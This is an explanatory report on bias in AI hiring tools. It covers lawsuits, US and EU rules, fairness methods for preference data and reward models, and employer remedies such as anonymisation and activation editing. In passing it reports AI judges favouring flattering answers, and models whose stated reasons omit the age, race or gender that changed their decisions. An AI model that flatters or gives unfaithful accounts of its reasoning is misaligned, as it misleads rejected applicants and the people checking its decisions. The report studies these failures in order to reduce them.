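It is unknown whether Workday's three disputed features include a language model trained on human feedback. Workday says that one of them, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application, then rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A chatbot could do that, but so could an embedding model or a simpler program. Of the other two, Spotlight rates applications against a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*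 (2026) notes that the court mostly referred to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it.

Human feedback cannot be the full explanation, because Mobley's applications go back to 2017 and the age collective's to 2020, while InstructGPT did not appear until 2022.

The plaintiffs also allege that bias comes from Workday training its AI on data about employers' current staff, which teaches it to prefer similar applicants. According to experts cited by KEYT, such a tool can favour men if most of the existing staff are men, even if nobody tells it to. Workday disputes the allegation. If the allegation is true, the problem resembles Amazon's, and recruiting different annotators would not fix it.

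### Other complaints

The technology involved is at least as unclear in several other complaints. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed one against Intuit, a software company, and HireVue, which supplies video interviews. It alleged that a Deaf Indigenous woman was denied a promotion because of an automated interview. HireVue replied that Intuit had not used its AI assessment in that interview, so the parties disagree about whether AI was involved at all.

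In August 2025 Arshon Harper, a Black applicant for technology jobs, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM. Harper alleges that the company's screening software, made by iCIMS, used details such as postcodes and colleges that can stand in for race. In January 2026 two applicants sued Eightfold, another vendor, under a law on consumer reports. They allege that it scored applicants without letting them see or correct the result. Eightfold denies breaking the law. Neither case has established that human feedback affected a decision.

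### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring tools each year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

This law doesn't require employers to reach any particular ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied, though that ratio may be evidence in a lawsuit under another law. The audits also leave out age and disability, the two characteristics on which post-training worsened models' treatment of applicants. An impact ratio compares groups of applicants, so the audit doesn't have to include a name-swapping test.

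The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, but only if they replace or substantially assist human judgement. The city's rules define that condition narrowly, so if the recruiter treats the chatbot's advice on Reed and Novak as one opinion among several, the law probably doesn't apply.

Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while the department had found one. The department had trouble identifying violations when employers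 didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that employers risk penalties of up to $1,500 a day per violation.

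### Changes in Washington and the states

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on AI and adverse impact. The order didn't change the statutes, so applicants like Mobley can still sue, but they are less likely to get a federal agency's support.

Some states, by contrast, have added rules on AI in hiring. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decisions, and a court may consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias. In January 2026, Illinois began prohibiting employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. In Connecticut, a law that took effect in October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to Mills. A Connecticut employer that rejected Danielle Reed couldn't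 defend itself by saying that the chatbot had made the choice.

### Do any of these rules reach preference data?

The US rules mainly concern the employer's decisions and the finished tool. They don't require anyone to show that annotators were representative or to publish the instructions they followed. Preference data could still become evidence. If an applicant sued over a chatbot's choices, guidelines telling annotators to favour one group might help prove intent. The applicant would first have to obtain the guidelines, probably from a model developer that isn't a party to the case. The Workday plaintiffs have struggled to get records even from the company they are suing.

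The European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers must assess whether such a system complies before selling it and monitor it afterwards, and employers must assign people to oversee its use. Providers must also examine training data for possible biases and manage steps such as annotation and labelling.

That wording could cover preference data if one company trained a model specifically for hiring. Its application is less clear when a vendor builds a recruitment product on another company's chatbot, because the vendor is the provider of the high-risk system but the chatbot's developer holds the preference data. The developer must separately document its training data and give information about the model to companies that build on it, but these duties don't require it to hand over annotators' individual judgements.

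The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for recruitment tools until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

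## Can feedback be collected and combined more fairly?

US law largely leaves preference data to developers, so they can choose whether to collect it more fairly. Researchers have proposed remedies for each step, from recruiting annotators to training the reward model. They have mostly tested how well a model reflects what different groups want, which may have little to do with how it treats Danielle Reed.

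### Recruiting a representative pool

The most obvious remedy is to recruit annotators who resemble the population. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had the polling company YouGov recruit nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. Each person read 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked the best of four answers to each. Three of the answers were designed to express different values, and the fourth was a language model's default answer.

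People in every country disagreed widely, but 21 leading language models gave much more similar answers to the same requests. In English, nearly all of the answers leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy rather than tradition and security, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to one request, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time.

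This uniformity limits what a model can learn from a representative pool. If both answers recommend Reed, an annotator who would interview Novak cannot express that preference. Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. Training on these sets taught models people's differing values much better than training on answers from 21 separate models. The researchers then used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons and published them.

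Recruiting through a polling company probably costs more than hiring on a freelancing site, and the developer has to decide which characteristics to balance. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, checked how often nine reward models agreed with the choices of people in the PRISM dataset. Agreement differed by 8 to 16 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched religious groups, depending on the model, but always by less than 6 points between genders. Some of that contrast may be due to chance, because the largest gap tends to be wider among many small groups than among a few big ones. Still, a company that balanced its team only by gender could miss the bigger differences between religious groups.

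### Repeating questions and rewriting instructions

Developers can show annotators some comparisons twice, weeks apart, to find the kind of unstable answers that Ghafouri and colleagues described. Someone who picks at random gives the same answer twice half the time, so one repeat catches only half of the guesses. A second repeat raises that to three-quarters. At a dollar per comparison, repeating one in ten of 100,000 comparisons once would cost $10,000. Nobody has shown that removing the unstable answers produces a better reward model.

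A cheaper approach is to repeat only the suspicious comparisons. In *SEAL* (2025), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues examined an open reward model trained on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic. After training, the model still gave the higher score to the answer the annotator had rejected in 26% of the pairs. They also had GPT-4 Turbo label which answers were helpful and harmless. Its labels supported the annotator in 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with the annotator both before and after training, but in only 34% of those where it disagreed both times. Ambiguous comparisons seem to be part of the reason. It would make sense to ask people again about the pairs where both models disagree with the annotator, but deleting them would be risky. The models can agree with each other because they learned from similar text, and the annotator may have a considered minority view.

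New instructions cost little to write, but the developer then has to pay for new comparisons, since the old ones reflect the old wording. One possible change is Coyne's proposal to separate questions of fact from questions of value. Another is to ask annotators what other people would prefer. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. This lets an annotator record disagreement that a single choice would hide, but the data then show the annotator's predictions about others instead of their own preference. An annotator who thinks Reed's sex is irrelevant might still predict that seven people in ten would take it into account.

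### Keeping disagreement in the data

Suppose ten annotators compare an answer recommending Reed with one recommending Novak, and six prefer Reed. A majority vote records a single win for Reed. If the developer keeps all ten judgements, the reward model is trained on six wins and four losses. Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity more than majority voting did. But several people have to judge each pair, so a fixed budget covers fewer pairs. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty can also undo the benefit by turning a 60% share into near-certainty.

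Padmakumar and colleagues tried to estimate disagreement without paying more people. For each pair in an existing dataset, they had Llama 3 70B choose between the two answers ten times, with enough randomness to imitate a group. If *k* of *n* choices favour the first answer, the pair gets a margin of

$$m = \frac{\left|k - n/2\right|}{n/2}$$

A split of five to five gives a margin of 0, nine to one gives 0.8, and ten to none gives 1. The reward model then learns by minimising

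$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B) - m\big)$$

where *A* is the answer that the human annotator chose, and σ turns a difference in scores into a Bradley-Terry probability. Subtracting the margin means that the reward model needs a bigger lead to satisfy the formula when the ten choices agree. Contested pairs therefore tend to end up with smaller leads than clear ones.

The researchers tested this on 150 pairs by comparing the model's predictions with their three annotators' estimates of what ten people would prefer. For the 106 pairs whose prompts allowed several good answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For the 44 with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The gain was larger on pairs from PRISM, from 0.47 to 0.66, but there were only 25 of them. The correlation fell slightly on two of the other five datasets.

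Ten choices by one language model are a poor substitute for the choices of ten people. The formula also ignores which answer the model favoured, so if all ten of its choices contradict the annotator, the margin is still 1, and training pushes the scores even further towards the annotator's lone opinion. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't settle how to represent minorities fairly.

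### Reward models that know the user

A reward model could instead learn what each person prefers. In the earlier example, the two groups picked the answer recommending Reed 75% and 10% of the time, so the combined figure of 62% was 13 points from the majority's figure and 52 points from the minority's. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that when there are two groups, the combined figure always misrepresents the smaller one more, and that the error grows with the size of the majority.

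A reward model can take the user as a third input, so that its score *r(x,A,u)* depends on the user *u* as well as the prompt and the answer. A separate component learns a profile of each annotator, stored as a list of numbers, from that person's past choices, and the reward model combines this profile with the text. People who weren't in the training data get a generic profile. On a dataset of preferences about summaries, the personalised models matched individuals' preferences better than ordinary ones did.

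The method needs enough data from each person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reduced the amount needed by building each person's reward from components that all users share. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, it predicted that person's choices 10% to 15% better than a single reward model did. Training a separate reward model for every user worked badly. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found that separate reward models for groups of annotators also fitted those groups better, but left open whether the improvement justifies the extra computing.

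Personalisation could make hiring less fair, because the user is the recruiter. If a recruiter tends to prefer answers that favour young applicants, a personalised model will learn to give those answers. Reed gives no feedback, so the model has no profile of what she would consider fair.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, keep one language model for everyone but train it to help whichever group it currently serves worst. Its goal is

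$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_0)$$

where *r_g* is the reward model for group *g*, the first term is the average reward of the least satisfied group, and *D* measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The method doesn't need to know anyone's age or sex. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats this until the groups settle. During reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise it.

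The researchers first tested a single reward model, which correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices when the two groups were the same size. When the other group was ten times larger, accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's by each group's standards.

| Training method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% |
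| One reward model, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, group A ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

MaxMin's training data seems to have had groups of equal size, so the second row is the fairest comparison. MaxMin's advantage for group B in that row is 8 points, or about four answers on a test of 50 prompts. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following instructions that gave the two groups conflicting tastes, so they were easier to sort into groups than real people would be. GPT-4 also judged the results.

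### When measures of fairness disagree

Protecting the worst-served group is only one possible goal. Suppose 80 people belong to group 1 and 20 to group 2, and the chatbot can give the recruiter one of three answers. The table shows how many people in each group would be satisfied.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview Reed | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Interview both | 70% | 50% | 66% |
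| Ask for more information first | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A developer who wants the highest average satisfaction would choose "interview Reed". One who wants to protect the worst-served group would choose "interview both", because it satisfies at least half of each group. The percentages also measure accuracy, because a reward model that marks an answer as satisfactory is right about the people who are satisfied and wrong about the rest. A developer who wants equal accuracy for both groups would choose "ask for more information first", although both groups like it less than "interview both".

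### Adding a fairness term to the reward model

Li, Fang and colleagues change the reward model itself. Their method, FaRM, takes a finished reward model and trains it further to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_\theta(x,a_1) - r_\theta(x,a_2)\big)^2\Big] + \lambda\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

The first term, the fairness term, penalises the reward model for giving different scores to *a₁* and *a₂*, two answers to the same question that express different groups' perspectives. The second term penalises it for moving its parameters θ away from their original values θ₀. The developer uses λ to balance the two terms. At λ = 1 the reward model doesn't change, and at λ = 0 it could avoid any penalty by giving every answer the same score.

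To get the pairs, Li, Fang and colleagues had models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each demographic group, then selected pairs of answers that the original reward model scored very differently. They measured unfairness as the gap in agreement between the best-matched and worst-matched groups, averaged over nine characteristics. They report that the gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points in a reward model built on Gemma and from 5.5 to 3.1 in one built on Llama.

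The reward models also became worse at their main task. The Llama model's average score on four standard tests fell from 90.9 to 82.3, and the Gemma model's from 65.4 to 60.8. Fairness improved partly because the models agreed slightly less with some groups they had matched well. The researchers also chose the best λ using the test data, so the results would probably be worse on new data. GPT-4o's simulation of how a Buddhist or a 60-year-old would answer may also be a caricature.

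A fairness term for hiring would need a different comparison, between how far "interview" outscores "reject" when Reed's résumé says Danielle and how far it does when the résumé says Daniel. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that a reward model scored an identical answer about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white or male person. That constant bonus cancels out when training compares answers to the same prompt, but the reward model also favoured content tailored to the person described, and that preference does not cancel out. To prevent unequal treatment, the fairness term would have to penalise any change in the gap between "interview" and "reject" when only the name changes.

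### Fair to annotators, unfair to applicants

Even a perfect version of these methods could produce a model that discriminates. Suppose a developer recruits a representative sample, and 60% of it prefers answers that steer a "young, energetic team" away from applicants over 50. A model that represents these people faithfully will disadvantage older applicants. Protecting the worst-served group may not help, since that group could be the people who most want to discriminate. This is a realistic possibility, because Lerner and colleagues found that people disagree about when unequal treatment is acceptable, and employers in the field experiments contacted fewer applicants with Black names.

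In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when preferences about jobs are biased. A model read a description of a person and recommended one of two job openings. Women held at least 90% of the jobs in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. The researchers varied only the person's name and pronouns. They started with 400 comparisons made by a language model and switched a growing share of them to favour the stereotypical job. They trained ordinary reward models on these comparisons, had each one select the best answers, and fine-tuned language models on its selections.

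The more biased the comparisons were, the more often the finished model recommended jobs that matched gender stereotypes. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. No comparison with a base model gives such direct evidence that biased preferences can cause biased decisions about work. The results don't show that real annotators have caused such bias, because the researchers added it artificially to comparisons about jobs, which may be rare in ordinary preference data.

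A common reply to the objection is that anti-discrimination rules should limit what annotators' preferences can determine. Annotators could decide how long an explanation should be, or whether six years of experience outweighs a degree, but not whether Reed's sex counts against her.

Gaebler and colleagues built a reward that can work this way. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 specific criteria and used 89 of them. A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. One criterion measures how much a recommendation changes when the model isn't given a person's demographic details. It records the size of the change but not which group benefits, so comparisons that favour stereotypes can't make the reward favour them through this criterion. The developer can also require the weight on an undesirable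 behaviour to be zero or negative, so that the behaviour's score can't raise the reward, whatever comparisons are used.

With this kind of reward, adding bias to the comparisons barely changed the job recommendations, whether or not the researchers restricted the weights. The test favoured the method somewhat, because biased comparisons made up only a quarter of the data used to set its weights, while the ordinary reward models' extra training used only biased comparisons. The method also takes a lot of computing, with about 2.35 million separate scores for one of the three language models, and it cannot directly control behaviour that the criteria leave out.

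Somebody still has to set the limits. Legislatures have set some of them, but a ban on considering Reed's sex doesn't settle whether a model may mark her down for a career break. A rule that group membership must never affect a decision would be wrong for disabled applicants who are entitled to an adjustment. Gaebler and colleagues use a language model to remove demographic details but tell it to keep those that are relevant, for instance to accessibility, so the model decides where the limit applies.

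Where the law allows discretion, the developer usually sets the limits, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. A representative body of the kind Coyne describes would have a better claim to speak for the public, but its majority could vote for weak limits, leaving applicants dependent on the same public opinion that the limits were supposed to restrain.

### Replacing annotators with a model

AI feedback avoids the problem of whom to recruit, but the judging model may not follow its written principles. Gaebler and colleagues gave Gemma the full text of Claude's constitution, which discourages flattery, and asked it to rank answers. It still favoured answers that leaned towards the user's opinion. Qwen's rankings were close to neutral, while GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, ranked such answers lower. The researchers could see and correct Gemma's tendency because flattery was one of their criteria,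 whereas an ordinary reward model would have learned it without anyone noticing.

Model judges have many other biases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists preferences for answers in a certain position, for longer answers, and for answers from the judge's own model family. Its proposed correction adjusts the judge's confidence for many groups of answers at once, and it reduced the biases and improved the judge's predictions. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several.

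Age is a particular concern because Bone and colleagues found a penalty for older applicants after post-training. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), model judges changed their verdicts on a text according to the author's stated age, and their explanations almost never mentioned age. Labels giving the author's gender had little effect. The texts were answers to questions and creative writing, so the judges might treat résumés differently.

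A developer could try to bring back human variety by telling an AI judge to answer as a member of a particular group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that this had little effect on average only because it moved judges closer to some groups' opinions and further from others', especially minorities'.

### Have any of these methods been tested on hiring?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether representative recruitment, repeated questions, margins, user profiles, MaxMin or FaRM changes which applicants a language model selects. The job recommendations in the experiment by Gaebler and colleagues come closest, but there the model chose jobs for people rather than selecting applicants.

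An earlier study used similar criteria for university admissions. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) altered the admissions scores on 1,112 real master's applications so that they favoured men. Models that learned from a general numerical summary of each application reproduced the bias, partly because the summary revealed the applicant's gender almost perfectly. Models that used specific criteria, such as past coursework and work experience, reduced the disparity and selected better applicants. All of these models predicted scores rather than learning from comparisons between a chatbot's answers.

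Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, tested a reward model on screening job candidates, but it learned from a language model's judgements. GPT-4o-mini labelled 255,000 reasoning steps as biased or unbiased, and the reward model learned to predict those labels. A language model then reasons through each case several times, and the conclusions whose reasoning the reward model scores as fairer get more weight in the final vote. This narrowed gender gaps in the screening task by more than 20%, which would reduce a gap of 10 points to less than 8. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the researchers' labels on 75% of a small sample, while the researchers agreed with one another on 88%.

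## What reduces bias when a model screens applicants?

An employer who uses a commercial chatbot controls what the model reads, what to ask it for and who checks the answer, but can't choose its annotators or retrain its reward model. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can also alter the model's internal activity. These remedies are available whether the bias came from pretraining, annotators or something else.

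### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is an extra sentence in the prompt. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested two such additions on seven models, using 120 real résumés from 24 industries. The researchers signalled gender with common men's and women's names, or with gender-neutral names followed by pronouns. Each model played a hiring manager and answered three separate questions: how qualified the applicant was, whether it would hire them, and what it would pay. The researchers then repeated the questions with a request for reasons, with a sentence about treating all candidates fairly in line with "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and with both.

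Across all models, women were about 14% more likely than otherwise identical men to get a yes, but five of the seven models offered them lower pay on average. Neither addition reliably reduced these differences. Chance could easily explain how much GPT-3.5's hiring decisions varied with an applicant's pronouns when the prompt lacked the fairness sentence, but almost certainly couldn't when the prompt included it. The largest pay gap in any industry, with women offered 89 cents for every dollar offered to men, also came from a prompt with the fairness sentence, although the largest of so many results is bound to look extreme.

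Gerszberg and colleagues measured bias as 1 minus a p-value, where the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if gender had no effect. Their scores are hard to interpret because a perfectly fair model would score about 0.5 on average, not 0, and a trivial gap can score close to 1 if the sample is large enough. The models they tested are also old, because the paper is based on a 2024 master's thesis.

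Newer evidence suggests that fairness instructions work in simple tests and fail in realistic ones. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With a plain prompt, racial gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small's interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

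The gaps in the three commercial models stayed about the same after Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds. Those phrases were a plausible reason for the models to favour minority applicants, so an employer can't count on spotting the risky part of a prompt by reading it.

Giving the model a fair-minded role doesn't reliably reduce bias either. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, casting the model as a fairness-trained expert instead of an ordinary recruiter narrowed men's pay advantage in three models and widened it in two, by between $143 and $633 a year.

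Telling a model not to discriminate can also make its decisions harder to challenge. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of four models on mortgage applications, compared the reasons they cited for otherwise matched applications from different neighbourhoods. With the ordinary prompt, the models cited "Other" significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 combinations of model, state and racial group. With a mild anti-discrimination instruction, they did so in 35. If hiring models behave the same way, an employer's instruction to be fair may leave rejected applicants with vaguer explanations.

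### Removing names

Deleting names from résumés is a more certain remedy than telling the model to ignore them, because a model can't respond to a name it isn't given. But other details can also reveal an applicant's ethnicity or gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated 100 nameless résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and with men or women. For example, volunteering at a mosque suggested a Malay applicant, and baking pastries suggested a woman.

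The models Tan and colleagues tested could usually identify both ethnicity and gender, scoring 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for gender, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then removed the details one type at a time for Gemini 3 Flash. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity almost perfectly, but the score for gender was 0.47, about as good as guessing. The gender score rose to 0.77 when the résumé also listed activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

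But deleting the languages might not hide an applicant's ethnicity. Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they didn't test whether mosque volunteering would still reveal ethnicity with the languages gone. The details were also deliberately stereotypical, and many real résumés will reveal less.

These details also affected decisions. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each version with the same résumé without the added details, then score every version from 1 to 100. Chinese men most often ranked first in both tests. Indian applicants did worst in the comparisons, and Malay women were least likely to get the top score. Some of these differences could reflect job skills, since a robotics club might suggest technical ability. But in a smaller check where only the languages differed, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested.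 None of the job advertisements required a particular language.

Deleting a name may also come too late if a model has already used it to write the résumé. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, each paired with 40 invented names. They then deleted the names, replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones, and trained a simple program to guess the applicant's gender from the remaining words. It was right for 83% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés, 88% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and 67% of a small Qwen model's, against 50% by chance. One clue was that the models tended to call women *Fachkraft*, a neutral German word for a specialist, and men *Fachmann*. The program could barely distinguish résumés written for Turkish names from those written for German ones.

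English has fewer gendered nouns, so English text may reveal less about an applicant's gender, and a clue to gender does harm only if a later model or recruiter acts on it. Still, if a recruiter wants an anonymous summary of Danielle Reed's application, the software should delete her name before the model writes the summary. Deleting the name will still leave wording that the applicant or a referee supplied, including words like "decisive", which raised salary estimates in the experiment by Keita and colleagues.

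Removing more details has a cost. A second language may be useful in payroll, and a disabled applicant may need to mention an adjustment.

### Asking for reasons

Some employers ask the model to explain each decision, hoping it will think more carefully. Tan and colleagues tested this by asking the model for two or three sentences of reasoning before its answer. They measured disparity as the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated of the eight groups.

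| Task | What disparity measures | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | Difference in the share of comparisons won | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Score and shortlist | Difference in the share of jobs where the group got a top score | 0.063 | 0.072 |

When models were asked for reasons, the average disparity rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in direct comparison and from 6.3 to 7.2 points in scoring. Some of the 18 models became fairer and others less fair, and no change was consistent enough to be statistically significant. Asking for reasons does not reliably reduce bias, but these results don't establish that it generally makes bias worse.

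Karvonen and Marks found that the racial gap seen when prompts included details about Meta disappeared when they asked the commercial models to reason before answering. The gap returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, as an employer with many applicants might.

Asking for reasons can also make a model stricter with everyone. In the experiment by Gerszberg and colleagues, the request reduced the chance of a yes by 15% to 40%, depending on the names and the rest of the prompt. An employer who added the request halfway through a recruitment round would hold later applicants to a higher standard.

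The reasons a model gives are a poor check on bias, as Arcuschin and colleagues also found. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned either.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and gender at all. As a model reads a résumé, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Some characteristics, including gender, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, and activations for text about women and text about men tend to lie at different points along that direction.

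To find the gender direction, the researchers gave the model short invented scenarios about men and women and averaged the model's activations for each group. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its usual spread, so that a few highly variable numbers wouldn't dominate. They then scaled the result to a length of 1. They did the same for race, using scenarios about Black and White people, and repeated the process at every layer.

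The next step was to find the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along each direction. Whenever the model read a real résumé, the software moved every activation to that midpoint. For a single direction, the formula is

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

where *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction, ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the activation's position along it, *b* is the midpoint and *v′* is the edited activation. Suppose Danielle's résumé is at 3.4 on the gender direction, Daniel's is at −1.0, and the midpoint is 1.2. The edit moves both to 1.2 and leaves the rest of each activation alone.

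In four open models, this edit reduced gaps that had reached 11 points to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college. Before the edit, the models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had found the race direction using other texts, so the edit also worked on clues it wasn't built from. Anonymising applications wouldn't prevent this bias unless it also removed the college.

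The models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points, Gemma 2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma 3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. In tests where the models had shown no bias, the share of applicants they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

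However, the edited model also needs a test of whether it still picks the better payroll administrator, because neither MMLU nor the acceptance rate measures this. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* derived a direction for expertise by comparing activations for résumés that did and didn't suit a job, and found that moving activations along it changed hiring decisions. If the gender direction overlaps with this one, an edit aimed at gender could also change how the model judges expertise.

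The results may not extend to every job or prompt. The real résumés all came from information technology, and most prompts lacked a detailed job description. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by other researchers that roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt format changed. Most employers also couldn't use the method. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, points out that editing requires access to the model's internal numbers, which the companies behind Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini don't give their customers.

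### Do recruiters correct the model or follow it?

Many employers rely on a person to make the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard on 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three of the men to interview. Four of the men were qualified and one was not. Two of the qualified men were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic.

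Participants showed no significant racial preference when they saw no recommendations or balanced ones. When simulated AI recommendations always favoured one group, about 90% of choices for high-status jobs favoured that group too, whether it was White or not. When the recommendations were only moderately biased, participants' choices matched them closely. Many participants followed the recommendations despite rating them as poor.

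The four qualified résumés were about equally good, so people could follow the recommendations without choosing a worse applicant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that recruiters would reject a clearly stronger candidate on a model's advice, but a small bias matters most in close decisions. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose against a stereotype, although no single comparison was statistically significant.

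The researchers used a laboratory task because "getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible", senior author Aylin Caliskan says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Kaya and Bogers had such data for *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) because Kaya works for Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They analysed 58,765 vacancies for which Jobindex's recruiters could look at or ignore an automatic list of suggested candidates.

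The study divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. The ratio was 0.70 for the system's list of top suggestions. Among the people recruiters contacted, it was 0.81 when recruiters ignored the list and 0.85 when they used it. Recruiters who used the list partly corrected its imbalance, with a ratio of 0.79 among the people they contacted from it. They then found a more balanced set of candidates in their own searches, with a ratio of 0.88.

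These recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others. The ratio also compares women and men in the whole database, not only those qualified for each job, so some of the imbalance may reflect which jobs were vacant. The suggestions came from a matching system rather than a chatbot.

Both studies' findings can be true because their conditions differed. Jobindex hid names, photos and gender, and its recruiters looked at about 106 CVs per vacancy and could search beyond the suggestions. Participants in the laboratory saw racial cues, had four minutes and chose from a fixed set. Human review probably works better when reviewers have time and other candidates to choose from. It would also make sense for recruiters to record their own choice before seeing the model's, though neither study tested this. If recruiters read only the applications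 that a model advances, they can't reconsider Reed when it rejects her, so they should also read a random sample of the rejected applications.

### What each remedy leaves

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness instruction | Gaps in simple prompts | Gaps that return with company details or stricter selection | Any employer |
| Asking for reasons | Gaps in some models and tasks | Influences that the reasons omit | Any employer |
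| Anonymisation | Direct responses to a name | Clues in languages, hobbies, colleges and wording | Anyone who can change the text before the model reads it |
| Editing activations | Responses to race and gender, including some indirect clues | Bias against other groups, and possible loss of ability | Companies running an open model |
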